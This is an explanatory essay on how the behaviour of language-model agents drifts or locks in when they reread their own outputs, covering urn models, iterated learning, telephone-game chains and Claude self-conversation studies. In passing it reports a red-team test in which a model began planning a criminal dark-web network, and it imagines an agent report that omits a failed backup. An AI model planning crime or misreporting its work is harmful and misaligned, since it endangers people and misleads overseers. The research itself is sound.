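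The urn counts each old act as one observation. An agent that overweights its own record might instead ask with probability proportional to (7 + *k*)², and send with probability proportional to the square of the other count. At a count of 70 to 30 it would ask 84% of the time. This would make the count more uneven and raise the probability again, until the agent eventually does only one of the two. The average across runs would also no longer match the prior. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* gives an example from recommendation systems, where this kind of reinforcement, called superlinear, eventually confines a user's clicks to one item, while sublinear reinforcement balances the clicks. *Large deviations for Generalized Polya Urns with non-binary increments* (2025) connects the same mathematics to the economist W. Brian Arthur's theory of increasing returns, in which early choices make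 a technology more attractive and so can decide which one lasts.

### How much memory it takes to lock in

Real agents fall between these cases, since a context window or memory file holds a lot but not everything. Suppose the agent sees its last *m* emails, *k* of which it asked about, and asks about the next one with probability (7 + *k*)/(10 + *m*). Equivalently, with probability 10/(10 + *m*) the agent ignores its record and follows the prior, asking 70% of the time. Otherwise it picks one of the *m* emails at random and repeats what it did then.

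Any act can therefore be traced back, copy by copy, to one that came straight from the prior. This takes *m*/10 copies on average, and each copy reaches back an average of (*m* + 1)/2 emails, so the origin lies about *m*(*m* + 1)/20 emails in the past. That is five or six emails if the agent sees its last ten, about 500 if it sees a hundred, and about 50,000 if it sees a thousand. A habit therefore lasts about a hundred times as long when the memory is ten times as long.

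In the very long run, the shares of time match the prior for any finite window size *m*. But if an agent handles twenty emails a day with a thousand in view, its starting point would keep affecting it for nearly seven years, so its users would see lock-in. In an experiment of a few hundred steps, the same model could therefore show convergence with a small memory and lock-in with a large one.

Memory doesn't have to grow quickly to make the effect permanent. Chazelle and Wang proved that a chain of sampling learners can preserve its starting hypothesis indefinitely if each learner sees slightly more data than the one before. For learner *t*, this much is enough:

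*m*ₜ = (4/*d*²) ln(*Nt* / (ε*p*₁))

Here *N* is the number of hypotheses, *p*₁ is the prior probability of the starting hypothesis, and ε is the accepted chance of losing it. The distance *d* measures how differently an agent that holds the starting hypothesis behaves from one that holds the most similar alternative. For cautious and bold assistants, *d*² is 0.36. A bold start survives with probability 0.95 if the first session reads 55 of its predecessor's emails, the hundredth reads 106 and the ten-thousandth reads 157. A slowly lengthening file could therefore preserve an agent's first leaning, even against a prior that favours the other one, while containing far less than the full history.

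### Evidence from outside the loop

So far the agent has learned only from an instruction and from itself. Most agents also hear from users, run tests and look things up. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, extended the theorem to learners who also observe events. If *Q*(*e*) is the probability of observing events *e*, the chain approaches:

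π(*h*) ≈ Σₑ *p*(*h* | *e*) *Q*(*e*)

This is the learner's posterior given the events, averaged over the events that tend to occur in the world. A fixed instruction is the special case where *e* is always the same. The result is approximate because the derivation assumes that every learner sees a representative sample of events.

Perfors and Navarro tested the idea on people who learned made-up words for 36 squares of different sizes and shades. In one condition the sizes fell into two clusters, in another the shades did, and in a third neither did. Every chain started with 36 random words and passed through twenty people. The final words sorted the squares mostly by size when the sizes clustered and by shade when the shades clustered. The agreement score was 0.70 in both cases, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. When neither clustered, the scores were near zero. There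 were only two chains per condition, but the contrast is large and in the predicted direction for both size and shade.

But outside evidence doesn't necessarily accumulate. Suppose the boss prefers boldness and makes one comment per session, which favours bold 80% of the time. An agent that read only the latest comment would be cautious with probability 0.48. If it also reads how the previous session handled two emails, the exact long-run probability is 0.50. Reading the record makes the agent slightly worse at learning what the boss wants, because the earlier session acted on its own noisy guess and the comment it saw isn't passed on. If each session passed on its full posterior, the comments would accumulate. After eight comments for bold and two for cautious, the probability of cautious would be below one in a thousand.

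Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, found this difference both mathematically and in experiments. The chains made no cumulative progress when people saw data from the environment mixed with examples from the previous person, but knowledge did accumulate when each person received the previous one's view of how plausible the hypotheses were. Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014) explain in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* that passing on a complete posterior amounts to passing on all the evidence that anyone in the chain has seen.

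Notes in an agent's memory usually contain more than a bare example but less than a full posterior. Whalen and colleagues studied a case in between. Each of 927 participants saw two to six of eight blocks tested on a noisy detector, along with the previous person's verdict on all eight. Their model predicted that accuracy would improve over the first few people and then level off, short of perfect in the harder tasks, and the results broadly matched. A memory line like "keep mornings free" is also a verdict, and it would be more useful to later sessions if it included the evidence behind it, such as two cancelled breakfasts.

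In *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, Bryson argues that Beppu and Griffiths made a mathematical error. They had compared transmission to the children's game of telephone, in which a whispered message decays. Bryson replies that listeners also have priors and use them to repair most of the noise, and that occasional discoveries can make up for what is lost. She also finds the experiments too short to be informative. Finally, she questions how anyone could have acquired the ability to discuss hypotheses if culture could accumulate only among people who already discussed them.

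This is unconvincing as a point about the mathematics. The learners in the model already have priors, and a prior repairs a message only by making it more like what the listener expected, which helps when the expectation is right. Bryson's objection that the model leaves out selection is stronger. In a simulation she describes, agents couldn't tell good food from bad, yet good eating habits spread because healthier agents lived longer and so influenced more of the others. Users apply the same kind of selection when they delete notes that caused trouble or stop using an agent that annoys them. The notes that remain then depend on what users tolerate as well as on the agent's prior.

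Feedback on results also limits the prior's influence without removing it. Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, analysed chains in which each learner inherits a design, reconstructs it imperfectly and then improves it by trial and error. On a problem with a single best design θ\*, such a chain settles on average at:

μ + β(θ\* − μ)

Here μ is the design that people find most natural, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, is larger when feedback is strong and copying is accurate. The experiment had 1,250 participants. To estimate μ, 250 of them only copied virtual arrowheads from memory, while the other 1,000 could also test variations for points. The chains stopped improving after about three people, and final designs lay roughly a third of the way from the natural shape to the best one. Average scores were 950 when the best shape was close to the natural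 one and 856 when it was furthest away. An agent that gets a score for its work could likewise settle well short of the best policy if its model tends toward a different one.

### Several sources and mixed company

An agent that searches its memory may find notes from a dozen sessions, or from other copies that share the same store. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) analyzes learners who each hear sentences from several people but must choose a single language. The population is very large, each learner samples a language from its posterior, and 5% of sentences contain an error. If each learner gets three sentences from one person, a language with a prior of 0.6 ends up with 60% of the population. If the three sentences come from people picked separately, and the languages are equally common at first, it ends up with 98%, as does a language with a prior of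 only 0.51.

This happens because each extra sentence in one language multiplies the odds in its favour by 19, so almost every learner whose sample has a two-to-one majority adopts the majority language. The more common language therefore gains a larger share of learners than its current share of the population, and the gain compounds. The outcome also depends on the starting shares. In Smith's example, the favoured language takes over if it begins with more than about 45% of the population, and otherwise the other one does. More data strengthens the effect, which is the opposite of what happens in chains of maximisers.

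Smith's learners assume that everything they hear comes from speakers of one language, and he suggests that the original theorem might hold again if learners allowed for a mixture of languages. An agent could also allow for a mixture if its notes were labelled with who wrote them and when. Without labels, a shared store of notes could lead all the copies to adopt whichever leaning was in the majority early on.

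The sources may also differ in their priors, for example when one model does the work and another writes the summaries. Navarro and colleagues mixed two kinds of sampling learner in equal numbers. One kind had a mild prior in favour of a grammatical rule, Beta(2,1), and on its own would follow the rule 67% of the time. The other had a strong prior against it, Beta(1,10), and would follow it 9% of the time. The mixed chain settled at 27%, below the 38% average of the two.

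The beta parameters explain the figure. Each learner saw ten sentences. The mild prior counts as three more observations, so it has a weight of 3/13 in what the learner does next, while the strong prior counts as eleven and has a weight of 11/21. Averaging 67% and 9% with those weights gives 27%. In a more extreme case, where 5% of the learners had a very strong prior for the rule and the other 95% had no preference, the population followed the rule almost 80% of the time. So a summarising model that runs only occasionally could have most of the influence over an agent's notes, if its leanings are strong and the working model's are weak.

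### Whether a language model has a prior

The analysis above treats the agent as a Bayesian learner, and critics can reasonably object that a language model is not one. But "prior" has a precise meaning for a model if its predictions are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the observations makes no difference. De Finetti's theorem then guarantees that the model behaves as if it had a prior over hidden rates or rules and updated it by Bayes' rule, even if nothing inside it looks like a prior.

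Falck and colleagues tested a consequence of this by having models continue from their own outputs. They showed each model 50 coin flips and let it generate more. A Bayesian's average prediction should stay the same, since flips that the model made up contain no new information. Most of the models stayed within the Bayesian range over 25 further flips, though GPT-4 often didn't, and departures were more common over 100. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination", because a model changes its predictions just by reading its own outputs. Their models, all from 2023 or earlier, are long out of date, but this effect is the simplest form of drift.

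More capable models tend to follow Bayes' rule more closely, at least on some measures. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families before any chat training and found that larger and more capable ones updated more coherently. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models answering immediately were far from following Bayes' rule. When allowed to reason first, the newer models came close to the exact answer on problems with a simple solution, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled harder ones by writing its own simulation code.

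Other errors could change where a loop ends. In *BayesBench* (2026), smaller models shown coin flips kept their predictions too close to 0.5, while larger ones often pushed theirs towards 0 or 1. If a model treated its own past acts as the larger models treated coin flips, it would behave like the urn with squared counts, and one option could take over. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model gave almost no weight to its strong prior after reading new evidence. It gave a probability of 0.51, when properly combining the two would have given 0.74. With a weaker prior, the final result depends more on chance. If the agent's prior were worth one observation instead of ten, the standard deviation of its final rate of asking would rise from 0.14 to 0.32.

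The weight a model gives to evidence also depends on how the evidence is presented. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine models the results of 64 coin flips, either as a full list or as a summary of the counts, and then measured how far new flips moved their estimates. A Bayesian would treat both forms as the same evidence, but for the models the list counted as between 20 and 53 observations and the summary as between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Compaction, which replaces an agent's full record with a summary, could therefore make a habit much harder or much easier to change while the habit itself looks the same. When the models first wrote out the counts while reasoning, both forms counted as between 58 and 67 observations, but the models also relied on the written count when it was wrong.

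The hardest problem for the theory may be that a model's prior can differ between sessions. Filbry and colleagues asked models for probabilities of related events. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule they tested. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro within one conversation, its answers contradicted each other in 10% of the scenarios. The weights are the same each time, but different wording produces different leanings. Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems doing science carry an explicit statement of their beliefs from one conversation to the next, which is similar to the posterior-passing that worked for Beppu and Griffiths.

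If the context has a maximum length and every token has some chance of being chosen, a loop with fixed software and a steady environment is still a Markov chain with a single stationary distribution. The influence of its starting state fades, though perhaps extremely slowly. Software that rules out unlikely tokens can break this guarantee. Even when it holds, the stationary distribution has to equal the prior only for a Bayesian sampler. A language model's behavior with an empty record doesn't establish how it will behave after a thousand rereadings, so an experimenter has to measure both.

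The predictions in the table assume learners that sample and weigh evidence correctly, unless a row describes an error. "Memory" means the amount of earlier output the agent rereads.

| What the agent rereads | Dependence on the start | Spread between runs | Effect of more memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | Fades | Runs differ on any one day but spend the same share of time in each state | Slower change, same shares |
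| Latest output and a fixed instruction | Fades, while the instruction's effect remains | Same pattern, around the prior updated on the instruction | Slower change, same shares |
| Its whole record | Permanent, with early entries counting most | Wide: each run keeps its own level, and only the average matches the prior | Later entries matter less and less |
| Its whole record, overweighted | Permanent | Each run ends with a single option | Any lead keeps growing |
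| Latest output and new outside evidence | Fades | Same shares of time, between the prior and what the evidence supports | Helps the agent learn the truth if the notes preserve the evidence |
| Unlabelled notes from many copies | Early majority usually wins | One option dominates each group of copies | Strengthens the majority |
| Notes from models with different priors | Fades | Same shares of time, closest to the model with the strongest prior | Gives the strongest prior more relative influence |

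## Chains of language models that rewrite each other's text

A chain of a language model's answers might reveal its prior, which the model can't report itself. If the model behaves like the sampling learners in Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, answers late in the chain are draws from the prior, wherever the chain began. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried this method on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

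### Using a chain to measure a prior

Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 the current age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. A small program then picked a new age, with every age from 1 to the predicted lifespan equally likely, and GPT-4 predicted again from the new age alone. For example, GPT-4 might predict a lifespan of 78 for a man aged 50, the program might then pick 31, and GPT-4 might predict 74. A learner in the theorem both draws a conclusion and produces the evidence for the next step, but here the program produced the evidence and GPT-4 only drew the conclusion.

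For each question, Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 predictions. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, to 1, so the software sampled tokens from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens. Other questions covered film takings, cake baking times and the reigns of pharaohs. The chains settled after 2 to 11 predictions, and the most common answers matched those from earlier chains of people. On pharaohs, GPT-4 did better than people, who overestimate the reigns because they assume modern lifespans. Zhu and Griffiths also applied the method to speculative questions that models tended to avoid. They started those chains at the year 2200, and the median date for superhuman AI was 2042.

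One test compared an elicited prior, for how strongly GPT-4 expected a protein to turn a gene on or off, with GPT-4's answers to new questions that used different sample sizes. For proteins that turn a gene on, a Bayesian calculation with the elicited prior correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86, but a flat prior, which treats every strength as equally likely, reached 0.85. For proteins that turn a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 with the elicited prior and 0.72 with the flat prior, though the flat prior gave slightly smaller errors. These results weakly support the claim that the chain had found the prior GPT-4 uses.

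The coin-flip chains are harder to interpret. In each round, GPT-4 saw ten flips and estimated how many heads the same coin would give in a hundred more, and that estimate set the odds for the next ten flips. By the twelfth round, most estimates were close to 0% or 100%. Zhu and Griffiths thought this matched human priors, citing chains in which Reali and Griffiths had people name objects. But Reali and Griffiths also ran ten chains with coins, and nine of those moved back towards the middle.

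A model with no expectations could have produced GPT-4's result. If it repeated the proportion it had just seen, chance would push that proportion up or down each round, and a chain that reached ten heads or ten tails would stay there. More than half of such chains would be stuck at an extreme by the twelfth round. A maximiser with a flat prior repeats the observed proportion, so the interpretation of the result depends on whether the model samples or maximises.

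Zhu and Griffiths assume that a model samples a rule. Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, argue instead that a model reading examples behaves as if it picks the most probable rule and then writes new examples from it. If so, a long chain ends at a peak of the prior, a hypothesis with a higher prior probability than those near it. A chain may not settle so completely if each step provides only a few noisy examples. For example, the office assistants who chose the most probable rule were still bold a tenth of the time.

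Ren and colleagues add a filter that removes any hypothesis that fails at the task before it is passed on. The chain then ends at a peak in probability among the surviving hypotheses. This makes amplification useful when a good rule starts out only slightly more probable than a bad one, but harmful when there are two good rules, because the slightly less probable one disappears. They tested the theory on four models, including GPT-4, with a puzzle in which some objects switch on a light. Each model inferred a rule from a few observations and wrote new observations for the next model to learn from. They report that the experiments supported their predictions.

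### Fifty generations of the telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured the texts themselves, without making assumptions about priors. They started with 20 scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments written by people. They instructed a model to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. Each later copy of the model received the same instruction and only the previous copy's output. With six models, three tasks and five repetitions per text, they ran 1,800 chains of 50 generations each.

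Software scored every text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Toxicity is a trained classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Positivity runs from −1 to 1 and is based on a dictionary that rates words as positive or negative. Difficulty is an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs, based on sentence length and long words. Length is the number of characters.

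To find attractors, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score at the end of the chain from its score at the start:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

Here *I* is the intercept and *s* the slope. A slope of 0 means that the starting text makes no difference to the final score, and a slope of 1 means that differences between starting texts survive in full. The attractor is the score that the line leaves unchanged. Setting final and initial both to *a* gives *a* = *I* + *sa*, so:

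position *a* = *I* / (1 − *s*), strength = 1 − *s*

Subtracting *a* from both sides of the fitted line gives final − *a* = *s* × (initial − *a*). Every 50 generations therefore multiply the distance to the attractor by *s*, much as each step in the chain of assistants multiplied it by λ₂.

Suppose the fitted line for positivity has an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of 0.4. The attractor is then at 0.3 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5 and has a strength of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.8 is expected to reach 0.3 + 0.4 × (−0.8) = −0.02 after 50 generations, 0.29 after 100 and 0.42 after 150. A cheerful text that starts at 0.9 is expected to fall to 0.66, 0.56 and 0.53 after the same numbers of generations.

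The fitted line implied an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. This fits the theory that the starting text loses its influence faster when less information passes from one step to the next. Rephrasing is supposed to preserve all of a text's meaning, whereas a continuation keeps none of the earlier text.

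Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties, and its scores quickly clustered tightly near zero. On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer.

Raising the temperature of Llama 3 8B strengthened the attractors when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from one, but not when it continued one. Perez and colleagues suggest that more randomness makes a constrained task less constrained but can have little effect on one that is already open-ended. They also compared two models with their base versions, which had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning strengthened the attractors for toxicity and weakened those for difficulty. It also moved the attractors for length and difficulty towards shorter and more difficult texts, but hardly moved those for toxicity and positivity.

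Testing only one step would have missed much of this. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first generation, but Llama 3 8B's was much less toxic after nine.

The measure gives an unreliable position when the attractor is weak, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. With a slope of 0.95, an intercept of 0.02 puts the attractor at 0.4, and an intercept of 0.03 puts it at 0.6. A straight line also can't represent two end points. If half of all chains ended at −0.9 and half at 0.9, regardless of how they began, the slope and intercept would both be 0, and the formula would give an attractor of full strength at 0, where no chain had ended. The positivity scores of both Llama 3 models split into two peaks, so a single position describes them poorly.

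### What tone says about values

Toxicity scores give limited evidence about enacted values. Developers train models to avoid insults, and the chains moved towards texts without them, although the trained tendency could have weakened as each model read the previous one's text. Fine-tuning strengthened this movement, but the base models ended up at about the same low level of toxicity, so fine-tuning can't fully explain the result. The score would also fall if a model declined to rephrase an insult and its polite refusal became the text for the next model.

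Neither score measures a model's priorities. The Friday report that leaves out the failed backup could be perfectly polite and full of positive words. An honest report would mention the failure and probably score lower on positivity. A rise in positivity along a chain could therefore mean that the models were becoming kinder, less candid, or just more likely to use certain adjectives. The models were also only asked to rephrase or continue a text, which didn't require them to choose between competing priorities. A test of values would need to have each agent read its predecessor's account of such a choice and then make its own, for example between reporting a mistake and playing it down.

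### Loops that never settle on one text

The models in these experiments are now several generations old. In later experiments, repeated rewriting also narrowed the range of texts, but many of the loops didn't converge on a single text.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. Each new version tended to resemble the one from two steps before. For example, a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate kept switching between "in this way" and "in this manner", and swapped a few other synonyms too. The paper measures this pattern as 1 minus the average share of characters that would have to be changed to turn one version into the version two steps later, so exact alternation scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81 on English sentences, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86, and Llama 3 70B scored lowest, at 0.60.

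The two-step cycle probably arises because paraphrasing works in both directions. If a model tends to reword A as B, then A is also a natural rewording of B. Translating back and forth, polishing and clarifying also produced two-step cycles. When Wang and colleagues required each version to differ from the previous two, the cycle grew to three steps, which is strong evidence for this explanation. Switching between four prompts or four models at random didn't break the cycle, and neither did replacing 5% of the text with synonyms. But Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates at each step and kept the most probable one, which favours repetition. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

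Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, compared always taking the most likely token with sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities. When the software always took the most likely token, chains soon repeated one sentence or alternated between a few. Without randomness, a chain that can produce only finitely many sentences must eventually repeat one, and it then repeats everything that followed. When the software sampled tokens, the chains kept producing new wordings. GPT-4o mini produced an average of 24 to 31 distinct sentences in 50 steps, depending on the source of the text, and 104 to 163 in 500 steps. In about two thirds to three quarters of the chains, at least one of the last 50 steps produced a sentence that had not appeared before.

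The formula for λ₂ used for the office assistants shows why a chain that cycles between texts hasn't converged. If text A always leads to text B and B always leads to A, both switching probabilities are 1, so λ₂ is 1 − 1 − 1, or −1. The chain spends half its time on each text, but the current text can always be worked out from the first text and whether the step number is odd or even. If each switch happens only 95% of the time, λ₂ is −0.9, and the effect of the starting text halves about every seven steps.

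Bayesian samplers can't produce such a cycle. The probability that a learner in the theorem's chain adopts the same hypothesis as its predecessor is:

*Q*(*h* | *h*) = *p*(*h*) Σₓ *p*(*x* | *h*)² / *p*(*x*) ≥ *p*(*h*)

The sum is at least 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so seeing a predecessor's behaviour never makes a learner less likely, on average, to share the predecessor's hypothesis than the prior alone would. Alternation requires the learner to be less likely to share it. The theorem describes learners that try to match their predecessor, whereas a model asked to paraphrase has to produce different text. An agent told to keep its notes resembles the learner, but one told to rewrite them every session may be closer to the paraphrasing model.

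Different starting texts also lead to different cycles. A sentence about the filibuster doesn't turn into a sentence about lunch, because the instruction preserves its meaning. In Markov chain terms, the loop has several recurrent classes, which are groups of states it can enter but never leave, and the starting text determines which one it enters. The loop can strongly favor certain wordings while the starting text still fixes the subject.

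### Words that add up to 100

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, tested a more specific property of these loops. This property, detailed balance, means that in the long run a chain moves from one state to another as often as it moves back, as the office assistants did between cautious and bold:

π(*f*) *P*(*g* | *f*) = π(*g*) *P*(*f* | *g*)

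Here π is the stationary distribution and *P* is the probability of each move. Every chain of Bayesian samplers has this property, because *p*(*h*) *Q*(*h*′ | *h*) equals Σₓ *p*(*h* | *x*) *p*(*h*′ | *x*) *p*(*x*), and swapping *h* and *h*′ doesn't change this sum.

Song and colleagues gave models a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another such word. In 20,000 attempts per model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and GPT-5 Nano produced 645. Gemini ended up alternating between "attitude" and "discipline".

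GPT-5 Nano's outputs were varied enough to test detailed balance on loops of three words. Detailed balance requires that going round a loop in one direction be as probable as going round it in the other. This was true within measurement error for the 140 loops in the data. In a second experiment, several models proposed formulas to fit a set of data, each time starting from an earlier formula. Song and colleagues gave each formula a score for how strongly the models tend to move away from it. The difference between two formulas' scores predicted the ratio of forward to backward moves between them, with a correlation of 0.92.

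We'd expect this result from the theorem, but it doesn't show that the models are Bayesian samplers. Gemini's alternation between "attitude" and "discipline" also satisfies detailed balance, since it moves in each direction equally often. The test on loops of three also needs moves in both directions between each pair of words, so it leaves out moves that only went one way. The formula experiment does show that a loop can have a consistent direction that has little to do with success. The models tended to move to formulas with low scores even when those formulas didn't fit the data any better.

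### Changing code without choosing the best

Most systems in which models repeatedly modify programs keep only the versions that perform well, so the model's own tendencies are hard to separate from the effects of selection. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) removed this selection. At each of 300 steps, a model changed a short program that steers a character around a grid, and the software accepted every valid change. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs.

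In 87% of these 150 chains, the model used fewer than 20 program structures in 300 steps. Most of its changes only replaced details, such as "left" with "right". When a simple program made random changes instead, it produced about 143 structures per chain. This comparison somewhat favors random changes, because a single one could replace a large part of the program being rewritten.

The wording of the instruction greatly affected the number of structures. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140, and "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to 1.7. The second figure is low partly because the prompt asked for a small change. But wordings with similar meanings often gave very different results, so a developer would find it hard to predict the behaviour of such a loop from the prompt.

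Gurkan and colleagues then tried four wordings on seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same structure, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 301 programs with 225 structures. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it, though they ran only one chain for each model and wording.

They describe the narrowing as convergence to attractors, and two-step cycles were again common. But a chain that visits one or two structures in 300 steps may never have left the structure it started with, which would be lock-in rather than convergence to an attractor. Counting the structures within each chain isn't enough to distinguish the two.

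### Passing on what an agent has learned

In all of these loops, the only new input after the start was the model's own text or chance. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) studied chains in which each agent also gathers its own evidence. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules, such as which settings of two dials make a machine work. Each agent played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Liu compared a chain of eight agents with one agent that played eight times and remembered everything. Scores ran from 0 to 5.

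The chains learned, but all six models learned less in a chain than alone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, averaged 2.21 with no information, 4.12 in the second half of a chain, and 4.57 as a single agent with its full memory. For most of the models, the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as the single agent on its fourth attempt.

To find out where the knowledge went, Liu varied what the agents and the writers of the notes could read. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where its chains lost the most:

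| What the next player has | What the writer of the note has read | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record of all games so far | 3.47 |
| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every game | No note | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record does as well as the one that played the games, so changing agents does not itself lower the score. Fitting the lessons into 300 characters lowers it somewhat, but writing each note from the previous note lowers it most. The differences are smaller over all 56 games, where the ordinary chain scores 3.77, a chain whose writer can read the full record scores 4.16, and the single agent scores 4.41. Asking for evidence, a revision of the old note, or a structured list of what was known helped little. An agent whose software summarises earlier summaries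 is in the same position as the ordinary chain, even if the full transcript is still on disk.

Liu connects the loss to iterated learning, where a chain loses evidence and moves towards what its learners expect. The notes show the loss of evidence more clearly than the move towards expectations. GPT-6.1 Sol's later notes stated about half of the rules correctly and only 6% wrongly, so most of the lost rules were left out rather than replaced by false expectations. The few errors often persisted, though. From one note to the next, the model repeated 60% of its wrong statements and corrected 16%.

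## What happens when copies of a model talk to each other

In Liu's chains, each agent saw only a short note from the one before, but when two copies of a model talk to each other, both see every earlier message. Anthropic set up such conversations before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and described them in the model's system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. It connected two copies, gave them an opening line such as "You have complete freedom", and let them write to each other for 30 turns. Neither copy had a task, and no person took part.

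In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other more and more profusely and used spiritual language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations (Anthropic gives no exact figure) had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or almost empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

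Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 of the conversations. All 200 contained the word "consciousness", on average about 96 times, and 99.5% contained "eternal". Emoji use was much less even. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but a single conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total uses.

Kyle Fish, who ran the experiments, recalled in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all the conversations went from discussing consciousness to "spirals of gratitude" and then to something like bliss. According to the page for his podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, this happened even in conversations that started adversarially.

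This ending depended on the copies having to keep talking. When Anthropic let them end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual phase, the emoji or the silence.

Giving Opus 4 a specific task or role made the spiritual bliss state less common but did not prevent it. In automated tests that assigned tasks or roles, some of them harmful, about 13% of interactions reached the state within 50 turns. In one test, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and the model began by planning a criminal network on the dark web but ended up writing short verses in the style of Zen Buddhism.

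### How the endings changed in later models

Anthropic ran a larger comparison for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. It covered several generations of Claude, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The opening instruction was always some version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The topics and endings differed considerably between models:

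| Model | Most common topic | Notable ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Ecstatic affirmations and cosmic symbols (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | Exchanges of single emoji (about 65%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular discussion of being unable to end (55%) |

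Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. The blissful ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, Opus 4.5 used 0.2, and Mythos Preview used 37.

For Opus 4, the web summary *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* estimates from the card's chart that consciousness dominated about 35% of conversations. The original card reported 90% to 100%, probably because that figure included any conversation that turned to the subject. The two results are compatible, but an attractor's apparent strength depends heavily on how researchers count conversations.

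Conversations between copies of Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent to the end. One copy typically opened by asking what the other's experience was like and requesting an unrehearsed answer. In one conversation, the copies compared their uncertainties, wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye, but each farewell prompted another. Some conversations began with a small project the copies had invented, but they drifted away from it within a few turns.

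No ending in the table appeared in every conversation, although both copies had the same weights and the conversations all began in nearly the same way. The urn model predicts this kind of variation for agents that reread their whole record. Differences in the wording of the opening instruction may also explain some of the variation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has no section on these conversations, and neither does Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 or September card for Claude Fable 5.1. The published results therefore don't show how the newest models behave when left to talk to themselves.

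### Debates between copies and between different models

Anthropic's conversations had no assigned subject and involved only one company's models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics, including the death penalty, school uniforms and tuition-free college. Each debate lasted 20 turns. The system prompts gave one agent a view in favour and the other a view against. The two agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed play. The models were mostly small and cheap, such as GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

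To compare the debates, Ko and Geiping used software that converts each message into 384 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They subtracted the average for each topic so that two messages about zoos would not look alike just because both mention zoos. They then checked whether each model's final messages in self-play occupied a region of their own, which they call a basin.

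Their basin separation score compares the distance to the nearest other model with the model's own spread. Let *a* stand for a final message from model A, *b* for one from model B, and *μ* for the average position of A's final messages. The spread *W* is the average of ‖*a* − *μ*‖², where the double bars mean distance. The score is:

*S* = (average of ‖*a* − *b*‖² for the nearest model B) / *W*

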